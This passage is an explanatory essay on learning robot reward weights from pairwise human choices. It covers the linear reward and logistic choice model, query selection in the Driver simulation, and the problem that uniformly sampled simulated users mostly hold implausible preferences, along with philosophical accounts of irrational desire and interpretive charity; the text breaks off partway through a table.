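# Learning reward weights from human choices, and the problem of implausible preferences

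## How reward weights are learned from pairwise choices

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods in robotics for learning how a person wants a robot to behave. The robot shows the person two ways of doing a task, such as two short stretches of driving, and the person picks the better one. A program uses a series of these choices to work out a set of weights, which are numbers that represent how much the person cares about features such as speed, lane keeping and distance from other cars. The robot then plans the behaviour that scores highest under those weights.

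People find it easier to compare options than to demonstrate what they want or rate it numerically. Many cannot demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion they want from a robot arm with several joints, and few can put a number on how good an action was. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives these reasons for its method, on which much of the later work builds. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the same method at length and adds that drivers can only show a car how they drive, which may differ from how they would like the car to drive.

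Each pairwise choice, however, provides very little information, at most one bit (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*), and a study may collect only ten or fifteen choices from each person. The result therefore depends a good deal on the learner's initial assumptions. The usual assumption is that a person might hold any weights at all, including weights that reward leaving the road.

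### Trajectories, features and the linear reward

A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving. A feature is a number measured on a trajectory, such as average speed. Engineers choose the features in advance, and a learner cannot discover a concern that no feature measures. Each feature has a weight, which gives how much, and in which direction, the feature counts. Multiply every feature by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is the linear reward:

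R(A) = w · φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + …

Here φ(A) is the list of feature values for trajectory A, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the results.

An example with two features illustrates most of the method. The first feature is a car's progress along a route, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of time it spends on the road. Trajectory A stays on the road throughout and completes 80% of the route, so φ(A) = (0.8, 1.0). Trajectory B cuts across the verge and completes the route, but spends only 60% of its time on the road, so φ(B) = (1.0, 0.6). Someone with weights of 0.6 on progress and 0.8 on road time gives A a reward of 1.28 and B a reward of 1.08, so they prefer A.

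A query is a pair of trajectories from which a person picks the better one. Both start from the same situation, and in driving experiments the other cars move the same way in both, so the person compares only what the robot's car does.

### What a single answer rules out

Suppose for the moment that people never make mistakes. Someone who picks A over B must then give A at least as much reward as B, which means

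w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0.

The inequality depends only on the difference between the two feature lists. In the road example, A has 0.2 less progress and 0.4 more road time, so the difference is (−0.2, 0.4). Choosing A therefore implies −0.2w₁ + 0.4w₂ ≥ 0, or w₂ ≥ 0.5w₁, which means the road weight must be at least half the progress weight.

A list of weights can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, with one axis for each feature. The inequality divides the space of arrows along a flat boundary through the origin and rules out everything on one side, leaving a half-space. Each further answer makes another cut. The feasible set consists of the arrows that remain after every cut and satisfy any limits the designer has imposed. Wilde and colleagues note that the set left by the cuts is convex, meaning that if two weight vectors both fit the answers, so does every weighted average of the two.

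Since all the cuts pass through the origin, they can never settle how long the arrow is. If w fits the answers, 2w fits them too. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, give this as their reason for bounding the length of the weights: multiplying w by any positive constant leaves every preference as it was. What the answers can reveal is the direction of w, meaning the signs of the weights and their ratios. A convenient way to deal with this is to set the length to one, which puts the candidates on a circle when there are two features and on a sphere, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, when there are more. (Multiplying by a negative constant is another matter. It turns every preference upside down.)

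In the road example, the circle's horizontal axis is the progress weight and its vertical axis is the road weight. The person's choice of A rules out half the circle, leaving the directions from about 27 to about 207 degrees, measured anticlockwise from the rightward axis. About 35% of the remaining half has positive weights on both progress and the road, which is where one would expect to find most drivers. Another 50% has a positive weight on the road but a negative weight on progress, and in the other 15% both weights are negative.

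That last stretch looks odd. It includes the weights (−1, −0.4), which give A a reward of −1.2 and B a reward of −1.24. A person with these weights picks A, just as the sensible driver did, so that single choice cannot rule the weights out. But this person picks A because they dislike B's extra progress slightly more than A's extra road time. Their ideal trajectory is a car standing on the verge, with no progress and no road time.

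How much an answer rules out depends on which pair of trajectories the person saw. If the two had made equal progress and differed only in road time, choosing the one that stayed on the road would have implied w₂ ≥ 0 and immediately ruled out the 15%.

### Allowing for mistakes

Real people are less consistent than this. They may hesitate between similar options, or care about something the features leave out. Most learners therefore replace the strict rule with a choice model, which gives the probability that a person picks each trajectory if their weights are w. The standard one is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

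P(A chosen over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (φ(A) − φ(B)))).

Under the logistic rule, two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely to be chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so mistakes are more common when the options are close. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) instead assumes that people pick the better option with a fixed probability of 0.85, however close the two are. Its learner still learned well from simulated users who answered by the logistic rule.

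With a choice model in hand, Bayes' rule does the learning. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any answers. After each answer it multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way:

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(answer | w).

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next query. Sadigh starts with a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length one or less (the unit ball). After several answers, the posterior has no simple formula, so in practice a program uses a kind of random walk to draw a large sample of weight vectors from it and works with the sample.

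When choices are noisy, an answer makes the weight vectors that disagree with it less probable but does not rule them out. Consistent answers over many queries lower their probability further. In the road example, a uniform prior over the unit circle gives the road weight a 50% chance of being negative. Under the logistic model, the choice of A lowers that chance only to about 44%, because the feature values differ so little that even someone with a strong preference for the road would choose B fairly often. If every reward were ten times larger, the choice would be much less random under the model, and the chance would fall to about 17%, close to the 15% of the noiseless case.

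The length of w matters once the model allows for mistakes. Sadigh justifies restricting w to the unit ball on the grounds that scale does not change the preference, which holds exactly for the noiseless rule. Under the logistic model, a longer w describes a more decisive person with the same tastes. Some learning algorithms separate tastes from decisiveness by keeping w short and multiplying all rewards by an extra number, which sets how noisy the answers are. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes this variant and calls the extra number a temperature parameter.

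To plan, the robot needs one set of weights rather than a distribution, and a common choice is the posterior average. In the road example, the average after one answer points in the direction of φ(A) − φ(B), which at unit length is about (−0.45, 0.89). Its road weight is positive but its progress weight is negative, so a planner that took it literally would keep the car on the road and go nowhere. Good behaviour isn't expected after one query, and further answers can move the average towards the person's real weights. The correction has to come entirely from those answers, because a uniform prior doesn't favour any weights over others.

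### The Driver simulation

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one small simulated world, usually called Driver. It shows the robot's car and one other vehicle on a three-lane road, seen from above. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, list five earlier papers that used it and add their own experiments. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues describe, a trajectory consists of five pairs of steering and acceleration commands, each held for ten time steps. The program computes four features at every step and averages them over the trajectory.

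The features need care, because the sensible sign of a weight depends on how the program measures the feature. Bıyık and colleagues give the exact formulas:

| Feature | Quantity averaged over the trajectory | A high value means | Sign most drivers would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre | The car is near the middle of a lane | Positive |
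| Speed | (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed | The car is far from its target speed of 1 | Negative |
| Heading | cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car and the road | The car points along the road | Positive |
| Closeness to the other car | exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances between the cars | The cars are near each other | Negative |

Two of the four features are penalties, so a negative weight on speed describes an ordinary driver who likes to stay near the target speed. Papers are often imprecise about this in their prose. Biyik and colleagues, for example, list a feature for "distance to the other vehicle", and a reader who took this description literally would expect a positive weight, whereas the formula in the table calls for a negative one. The sign also flips if an engineer records the negative of a feature so that larger values are always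 better, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora do with path length and jerk in a different task.

Bıyık and colleagues also rescale the features so that each varies by the same amount when the car takes random actions. Without that step, equal weights on heading and speed could have very different effects on the reward.

Sadigh's original version had a fifth feature, which rose as the car neared the edge of the road. The four-feature version doesn't directly measure whether the car leaves the road. Only the lane-keeping and heading features can reward the car for staying on the road, and only if their weights have the right signs.

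### Choosing what to ask

Each answer gives so little information that the choice of queries matters, and most papers in this line of work are about choosing them well. Sadigh and colleagues built each query from scratch. Their program searched over starting positions, movements of the other car and two sets of commands for the robot's car to find the pair that would remove the most "volume" (total probability before rescaling), whichever way the person answered. In effect, it looked for pairs that split the current posterior evenly. On simulated drivers, this method came closer to the true weights than random queries or queries picked from a ready-made list. They measured closeness by weight similarity, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which many papers call "alignment".

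If we ignore errors from sampling and from the search itself, choosing queries one at a time in this way provably removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy, provided it uses about three times as many queries as that strategy.

Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a query with two identical trajectories. Everyone has to guess between them, so the posterior splits evenly, but the answer gives the learner no information. The method had worked in practice because the search tended to get stuck before it found this optimum. Even when the trajectories differed, it could favour hard questions. For example, a robot that knows only that someone's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second may ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. This question splits the range evenly, but hardly anyone could answer it.

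Information gain, their replacement for volume removal, is the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own expected uncertainty in answering. For two identical trajectories, both quantities are one bit, so the gain is zero. If half the candidate weights make the person almost certain to choose A and the other half make them almost certain to choose B, the gain is close to one bit. In tests with 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, including Driver, information gain learned faster than volume removal, and it has since become a common default.

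Later work has changed other parts of the procedure. Wilde and colleagues choose pairs for which mistaking one person's weights for the other's would lead to the worst behaviour. Their later paper replaces the choice with a slider, so people can show how strongly they prefer one trajectory. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh ask several varied questions at a time to reduce waiting. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds assumptions about which features a person attends to in each query, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends information gain from linear rewards to neural networks.

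None of these ways of choosing queries accounts for whether the weights make sense. They favor queries that separate candidates to which the posterior still gives substantial probability, and a driver who wants to be close to the other car counts as much as one who wants to keep away until the answers tell them apart. Knowledge about which weights are plausible would belong in the prior. *CRED* (2026), a method that also designs the road situations in which people see the trajectories, acknowledges that domain knowledge could supply a non-uniform prior but uses a uniform one in all its experiments "for generality".

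## Simulated users with randomly drawn preferences

Most tests of these learners use a program instead of people to answer the queries. The experimenter gives the program weights chosen at random from the whole range that the uniform prior covers. As a result, most of the simulated users have at least one preference that hardly any driver would share.

### Why experiments need simulated users

To check whether a learner has found someone's weights, a researcher has to know those weights, and nobody knows them for a real person. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for learning from preferences, gives this as its reason for using simulated humans, whose answers come from a reward function that the experimenter wrote down. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the same reason in robotics.

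Some studies use real people, but they score the learned weights only indirectly. When Wilde and colleagues tested their slider in 2021, they asked each participant ten extra questions and checked how well the learned weights predicted the answers. They also asked participants to rate the final trajectory. Their two studies had 18 and 14 participants. In the same paper, they simulated 284 runs of 20 queries for each of six methods. That required about 34,000 answers, more than a laboratory could easily collect from volunteers.

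To simulate a user, the program first draws the user's weights as a direction on the unit sphere, with every direction equally likely. A standard way to do this is to draw one number per feature from a bell curve centred on zero, then divide each number by the length of the resulting vector. The program then answers queries according to the choice model. In the road example, a user with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives trajectory A 0.2 more reward than trajectory B. The logistic rule turns this gap into a 55% chance of choosing A, and the program picks an answer at random with that probability. After each answer, the experimenter can compare the learner's estimate with the true weights.

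Bıyık and colleagues made their 100 simulated users this way. For the slider study, Wilde and colleagues drew 71 weight vectors uniformly and ran each one four times, varying how readily the user pushed the slider to its end.

### How many of them want something odd

In their 2020 paper on maximum regret, Wilde and colleagues also drew simulated users' weights from all vectors of length one. They noted that such draws can include "irrational" users, since a negative weight on heading would encourage the car not to follow the road. Such a user prefers a car that sits sideways across the road or faces the wrong way. Whether that preference is irrational is debatable, but the frequency of such users is easy to calculate.

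On a uniform sphere, flipping the sign of any weight gives another vector that is just as likely. The signs therefore behave like independent coin tosses. If d features each have a known sensible sign, the share of users with every sign right is

1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 2⁻ᵈ.

Driver has four such features, so 1 user in 16 has sensible signs on all four weights. Among 100 users, we would expect about 6 with no reversed weights, 25 with one, 37 or 38 with two, 25 with three and 6 with all four. A user in the last group wants a car that straddles the lane markings, avoids its target speed, points away from the direction of the road and drives close to the other vehicle.

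Most of the reversed weights are not tiny. In four dimensions, only about one in eight has a size below 0.1, whereas a typical weight has a size of about 0.5.

The exponent counts only features for which one sign is clearly more sensible. The slider study used ten features, and three of them recorded which lane the car ended in, where people may reasonably differ. If the other seven each have one sensible sign, 1 in 128 uniformly drawn users has all seven right, and a uniform sample of 71 users from the whole sphere has a 57% chance of containing no such user. In the 2020 paper's Mobile task, a robot crosses a building with 18 areas that the user would like it to use or avoid. Either sign makes sense for an area, so only travel time has an obvious sign, and that sign is wrong in half of uniform draws.

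### When a reversed weight changes what the car does

A reversed weight affects the car only if it changes which trajectory scores highest, and often it doesn't. One reason is that features overlap. A car that follows the middle of its lane also points along the road, so a strong preference for the lane centre can outweigh a mild preference against the correct heading. Another is that the planner may have few good options. In an example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, a robot has to go around an obstacle. Over a wide range of weights, the best path is the tightest detour on one side, and the robot switches to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

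Wilde and colleagues measured this effect in Driver. They compared 3,000 random weight vectors with one user's weights, then compared the resulting behaviour. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over their range, but the errors in behaviour fell into a few clusters, even though the car could steer and accelerate by any amount.

The road example can show both outcomes. Suppose a user has weights w\* = (0.995, 0.1), so they care almost entirely about progress but mildly prefer the road. The learner arrives at ŵ = (0.995, −0.1), which is right except for the sign of the road weight. The table includes the earlier trajectories A and B and two new ones that complete the route, C entirely on the road and D entirely on the verge.

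| Trajectory | Progress | Road time | Reward under w\* | Reward under ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stays on the road, completes 80% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.896 | 0.696 |
| B: cuts across the verge, finishes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.055 | 0.935 |
| C: stays on the road, finishes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.095 | 0.895 |
| D: drives on the verge throughout, finishes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

If traffic is heavy and the car can manage only A or B, B scores higher under both sets of weights, so the wrong sign makes no difference. On a clear road all four are possible, and the user would choose C. But D scores highest under the learned weights, so the car drives the whole route on the verge.

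### How researchers score the result

With the true weights in hand, researchers mostly use one of two scores. One is the weight similarity that Sadigh and colleagues used:

weight similarity = (ŵ · w\*) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w\*‖).

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Relative reward compares behaviour. If T̂ is the best trajectory under the learned weights and T\* the best under the true ones, then

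relative reward = (w\* · φ(T̂)) / (w\* · φ(T\*)).

In the verge example, a car that never touches the road gets a weight similarity of 0.995² − 0.1², or 0.98. Its relative reward is 1 in heavy traffic and 0.995/1.095, or 0.91, on the clear road. The relative reward correctly reflects how little this user cares about the road, but it doesn't account for anyone who might be standing on the verge.

More generally, if one weight of size a has the wrong sign and all the others are exact, the similarity is 1 − 2a². Published scores are low enough to allow such an error. In the slider study's comparison condition, where users chose one trajectory or answered "about equal", the average similarity after 20 information-gain queries was 0.79. With ten features, a typical weight has a size of about 0.32, and reversing one such weight with the other nine exact would give a similarity of 0.80. The relative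 reward in the same runs averaged 0.98, up from about 0.5 before the first question.

Both scores have drawbacks. A ratio of rewards makes sense only when the rewards are positive, and random signs often make them negative. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that researchers therefore have to rescale the rewards first. With weight similarity, one lucky answer can align the learner's average weights with the true weights while the learner is still very uncertain. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) therefore average the similarity over the learner's whole distribution in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a study in which the person rather than the learner picks the pairs.

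*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a newer score that compares rankings instead of weights. The method ranks a set of trajectories once by the person's preferences and once by the reward function, then measures the agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the table above, the true and learned weights agree on three of the six pairs of trajectories and disagree on the other three, so tau is 0. The score reveals the reversed sign because the set includes trajectories that differ only in road time. It also works for real people because it needs only a ranking from them.

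### What the scores predict about new situations

The 2020 paper compared maximum regret with information gain in three tasks, with 200 ten-query runs per task. In Driver, information gain estimated the true weights more accurately, but the two methods produced equally good behaviour. In Mobile, both methods estimated the weights poorly, but maximum regret still found the user's best path within five queries in nearly every run, so good behaviour evidently did not require accurate weights.

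A robot also has to behave well in situations it did not meet during learning. In a separate test, Wilde and colleagues generated 40 random users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. They scored every estimate in one Driver scene and in five new scenes where the other car started somewhere else. The error in behaviour in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in behaviour in the first scene, but only 0.28 with the error in the weights. In a version of Driver with more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In Mobile, neither error predicted the error in behaviour in new situations, because each feature concerns one area of the building and a trip through some areas reveals little about the others.

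When the similarity between the estimated and true weights was 0.98 or higher, the car behaved optimally in every new scene. The verge example has a similarity of exactly 0.98, so this level does not guarantee optimal behavior in other tasks.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora are less optimistic about both scores. In one of their examples, a robot chooses between smooth curved paths, and the user cares equally about the path being short and being gentle. Two estimates of the user's weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have a similarity of 0.98 to the true weights. With one goal location, the first estimate gets a relative reward of 0.98 and the second gets 0.92. When the goal moves, the second estimate leads to exactly the path the user wants, and the first estimate's relative reward drops to 0.95.

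They also prove two theorems about the worst case. First, if weight similarity is even slightly below 1, there is no upper limit on how much reward the user can lose. Second, unless the relative reward in the training scene is perfect, there are test scenes in which a score above zero is not guaranteed.

Both results range over all possible planning problems, and in a particular task the first is less alarming than it sounds. The learned trajectory T̂ is the best one under ŵ, so ŵ · (φ(T\*) − φ(T̂)) cannot be positive. Subtracting it from the user's loss therefore cannot make the loss smaller:

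w\* · (φ(T\*) − φ(T̂)) ≤ (w\* − ŵ) · (φ(T\*) − φ(T̂)) ≤ ‖w\* − ŵ‖ × ‖φ(T\*) − φ(T̂)‖.

Two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, so the loss is at most 0.2 times the distance between the two feature lists. The loss is therefore bounded if the features are bounded. On the clear road that distance is 1, which limits the loss to 0.2, and the actual loss is 0.1.

To see how often the scores fail in practice, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew 40 sets of 100 weight vectors, with every weight between 0 and 1. In each set, they picked some of the vectors as users and, without any learning, treated all 100 as estimates of each user's weights. The table lists their average correlations next to those from 2020.

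| Study and task | Range of the users' weights | Weight score with behaviour | Behaviour in training with behaviour in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues, Driver | Whole sphere | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wilde and colleagues, Driver with more features | Whole sphere | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Wilde and Alonso-Mora, Driver | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Wilde and Alonso-Mora, navigation near people | 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
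| Wilde and Alonso-Mora, arm serving drinks | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. In Driver, the correlation between training and test behaviour ranged from −0.57 to 0.90 across individual users and scenes.

### Does it matter where the users come from?

The drop from 0.92 to 0.48 in Driver can't confidently be attributed to the change in simulated users, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. In 2020, about 37 or 38 of the 40 users would have had at least one reversed weight, while the later study allowed no negative weights. But the 2020 paper also gives a single correlation for each task, whereas Wilde and Alonso-Mora computed one for each user and scene and averaged them. Restricting the weights to positive numbers also makes the estimates better, since two random vectors of four positive weights have an average similarity a little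 above 0.75 and can never point in opposite directions. Correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores narrows, but this can't fully explain the results either, because the correlation for the weight score rose from 0.28 to 0.45.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora say they assume positive weights "without loss of generality". This is true for one user whose weights are known, because any feature with a negative weight can be recorded with the opposite sign. For an unknown user, choosing the right sign requires already knowing what they want. In Driver, positive weights describe sensible people only if the signs of the two penalty features are flipped.

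No published experiment seems to have changed only whether the users came from the whole sphere or from its sensible part, but two come close. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) tests a new way of preparing the set of trajectories from which a learner picks its queries. The usual way is to draw weights uniformly and plan the best trajectory for each. The paper notes that generating random users "is not trivial" here, because users drawn uniformly would come from the same distribution as the usual set and give it an advantage. It therefore took users from a pool of 20 weight vectors produced by each method. With the usual set, learning stalled for users from the new method's half of the pool. With the new set, learning went well for users from both halves. The source of the users can therefore affect which method looks better, although all of these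 users had weights with sensible signs.

The other is *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (2020), which presents a method that infers what people want from how they use a system and then improves the system accordingly. Its simulations used either a hand-made reward function or a random one. The method helped in both cases, but less with the random reward, and the paper suggests that a random reward is harder to recover from the behaviour it produces. This is evidence that users with random preferences can be harder to learn from, though the method does not use pairwise choices.

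In some simulations, how the users' preferences are drawn cannot matter. Mirenzi and Admoni drew the true weights uniformly from the sphere in each of 50 trials, with 10 to 30 features. Their simulation contains no trajectories. It draws the dividing planes directly on the sphere, and the learner starts with a uniform belief, so no direction is special. Limiting users to positive weights would therefore leave the average result unchanged, even though, if every feature had a sensible sign, practically none of the simulated users would have had all the signs right. Any effect of how preferences are drawn has to come from the trajectories, through the queries they make possible and the way a planner chooses among them.

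### For and against arbitrary users

The main argument for arbitrary users is that the test then assumes nothing about what people want. An experimenter who picks sensible users by hand may unintentionally pick the ones their method handles well. Drawing users uniformly also matches the learner's uniform prior, so the test measures how the learner performs on average if its assumptions are true. For some features, a positive weight is also no more sensible than a negative one. *CRED* draws 1,000 random weight vectors, clusters them and uses the ten cluster centres as its users, to show that the method can learn a diverse range of rewards. *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* justifies its random reward as a check on the "most uncontrollable behaviors", but concedes that real users' rewards are unlikely to be random.

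That concession is the main argument against drawing preferences at random. In Driver, fifteen sixteenths of the simulated users behind an average score have at least one reversed weight. A method could improve its average by serving them well while doing worse for the remaining sixteenth, who most resemble real drivers, and the published average would not reveal it. The test also penalises correct knowledge. A learner that assumed people want the car to follow the road would be wrong about half of the simulated users, and would look worse than a learner that assumed nothing. This makes it hard to use such tests to judge limits on the weights.

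I find the case against stronger for Driver than for tasks like Mobile, where most weights could reasonably have either sign.

Recent papers choose simulated users' weights in different ways. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) gives each of three features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so 98 of the 125 possible users have at least one negative weight. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws weights for 40 users from a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights are never negative and each user's weights sum to one. With the paper's parameter setting, most of a user's weight tends to fall on one or two of the five features.

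Other papers set the weights by hand. *QuickLAP* (2025), a driving study in which people correct the car and explain why, gives its off-road feature two to four times the weight it gives speed, depending on the scenario. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses a single set of weights for a robot moving among pedestrians, positive for clearance, progress and smoothness, and negative for collisions and making people swerve. Hand-set weights avoid users with absurd preferences, but they test the learner on only a few simulated users, all invented by the experimenter.

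## What makes a preference implausible

Wilde and colleagues called a simulated user "irrational" who wants the car not to follow the road. The word has at least five meanings, and only some of them fit this user.

### Five meanings of "irrational"

It can mean that someone's choices contradict each other. A person who prefers trajectory A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option among the three. No weights can represent such a person, because the three reward gaps always cancel:

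w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) + w · (φ(B) − φ(C)) + w · (φ(C) − φ(A)) = 0.

If the sum is zero, the gaps can't all be positive.

A choice model allows for random error, which can produce a cycle even when a person's preferences are consistent. Someone who finds three trajectories equally good and guesses when comparing each pair will give cyclic answers one time in four, so a single cycle is weak evidence of inconsistent preferences.

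A preference can also be consistent but have no apparent point, like wanting every trip to end on an odd-numbered minute. Another may have an obvious point but endanger people or break the law, like wanting to speed past a school to get home sooner. Such a preference can be common, as speeding is. Other preferences are merely rare. Few people like to ride with the windows open in winter, but those who do harm nobody and can easily explain why they like it.

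Suppose the user with the negative heading weight has weights of 0.5 on lane keeping and −0.5 on each of the other three Driver features, so that only the heading weight is reversed. The heading feature is 1 when the car points along the road, 0 when it is sideways and −1 when it faces backwards. If nothing else differs, these positions add −0.5, 0 and 0.5 to the reward. The user therefore prefers backwards to sideways, sideways to forwards, and backwards to forwards, and these preferences are consistent.

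Reversed weights don't make simulated users especially error-prone either. Most users in the Driver runs of Wilde and colleagues would have had at least one reversed weight. Yet on average they had an 84% chance of picking the option they preferred when the learner chose queries by information gain, and 94% when it chose them by maximum regret.

This user's preference is open to objection because it is rare, has no apparent point and is dangerous. A car that faces backwards and keeps to its target speed is driving against the traffic. The danger is reason enough to refuse the request, whatever the user's motives. It is harder to say whether someone can be at fault merely for wanting something pointless.

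### Can reason condemn what someone wants?

David Hume thought not. In a passage that Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, quotes, he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to let the whole world perish rather than have one's own finger scratched. His argument, as Parfit reconstructs it, has two premises:

1. Reasoning is concerned only with beliefs, and with whether they are true or false.
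2. A desire cannot be false.

It follows that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief. A passenger who wants the car sideways has made a mistake if they want this because they think it will stop faster, but not if they know the facts and want it for its own sake.

Parfit rejects the first premise. He argues that we have reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that these reasons are usually whatever makes a thing worth wanting. Someone who helps a stranger does it because the stranger needs help, and would seldom give "I wanted to" as the reason. A desire for something that is in no respect worth desiring is therefore open to rational criticism, even if every belief behind it is true.

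Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. This man cares about pain and pleasure in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is just a name in a calendar. Parfit concludes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational".

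The philosopher Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man by suggesting that we imagine him in detail, as someone who feels a kind of Buddhist detachment from pain every Tuesday. His choice then looks much less strange. Richard Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this man is avoiding suffering, as anyone would, and his suffering happens to vary with the day of the week. Chappell tests this by offering him either intense suffering on a Tuesday, without the detachment, or moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering because it fell on a Tuesday, and if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as before.

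The same test works on odd driving preferences. When one starts to look reasonable, we have often imagined some other benefit that comes with it. A query that holds this benefit fixed can show whether the person cares about the benefit or about the odd behavior itself.

Parfit's view is also more permissive than the Tuesday case suggests. He thinks that physical likes and dislikes, such as a love of cold showers or a hatred of squeaking chalk, can't be irrational, however unusual they are. He even defends a whim, borrowed from Thomas Nagel, that there should be parsley on the moon. So on Parfit's account, a passenger who enjoys the feeling of sliding sideways is not irrational. A passenger would be irrational only if they wanted the car sideways without enjoying it or seeing anything good in it, and a heading weight of −0.5 is consistent with either kind of passenger.

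### Does consistency need limits on what people may want?

Many people who agree with Hume about single preferences still think that cycles are irrational. John Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), calls them moderate Humeans, as opposed to extreme Humeans, who don't criticise even cycles. The moderate position is close to the usual practice in preference learning, which allows any weights but assumes that each person has some set of weights.

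Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. Suppose a driver prefers the motorway to the coast road, the coast road to the back lanes, and the back lanes to the motorway. If accused of inconsistency, the driver can reply that taking the back lanes when the motorway was available is a different option from taking them when the coast road was. There are then more than three options and no cycle among them. Anyone can answer any charge of inconsistency this way, so a ban on cycles rules nothing out unless some differences between options are too trivial to justify a preference. But calling a difference too trivial limits what people may reasonably want, which the moderate Humean hoped to avoid.

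*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate view. It replies that decision theory starts from a description of the options that already includes everything relevant to the person. The theory does not assess whether that description is legitimate, so it need not judge which differences matter.

In preference learning, the engineer supplies that description. Each feature depends on one trajectory alone, so the learner can't represent a preference for the back lanes that depends on what else was available. If features could also record the rejected option, any cycle of choices could be fitted by some set of weights. So even a learner that allows any weights relies on the engineer's earlier judgement about which differences count.

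### Charity in interpreting other people

A robot that learns from a person's choices has to infer what the person wants, not whether the person is rational. Philosophers have studied this problem of interpretation separately.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks what would settle his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One constraint is that the desires and beliefs we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is the principle of charity, which Lewis shares with Donald Davidson. Davidson looks for a theory on which the other person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis's version makes allowances for a person's history, so we shouldn't rule out that Karl has learned to like raw eel just because we never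 did. Lewis accepts that charity relies on our own opinion of what is worth wanting, since the alternative is to rely on an opinion we don't hold.

Lewis argues in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that an interpretation of someone needs to do more than fit their behaviour. Suppose we interpret a person by assigning a probability and a desirability to every way the world might be. Some of these worlds differ only in ways that don't affect what the person observes or does. If we swap the probabilities and desirabilities of two such worlds, the interpretation still predicts the same behaviour. Enough swaps turn a sensible interpretation into a perverse one that fits equally well, in which the person longs for unobserved parts of the world to be horrible.

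Under the principle of charity, we presume that people have ordinary preferences, such as wanting a long life. A perverse interpretation would be that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis describes charitable presumptions as defeasible, meaning that evidence can overturn them. In a Bayesian learner, they would be a prior that gives implausible reward weights a low probability without ruling them out.

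A follower of Hume can accept all this, because charity is a rule for the interpreter and doesn't imply that Karl would be irrational if he wanted something strange. Charity is therefore a better basis than Parfit's argument for calling a weight implausible, since it depends only on what people are likely to want.

### An odd aim or an ordinary aim badly pursued

Lewis's argument relies on facts the person never observes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) finds a similar problem even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

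A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce the person's actual behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some compatible planner exists. This is easy to prove, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

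Suppose a driver stays on the road when it is clear and pulls onto the verge when a lorry blocks the lane. All five of these explanations predict exactly that:

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans |
|---|---|
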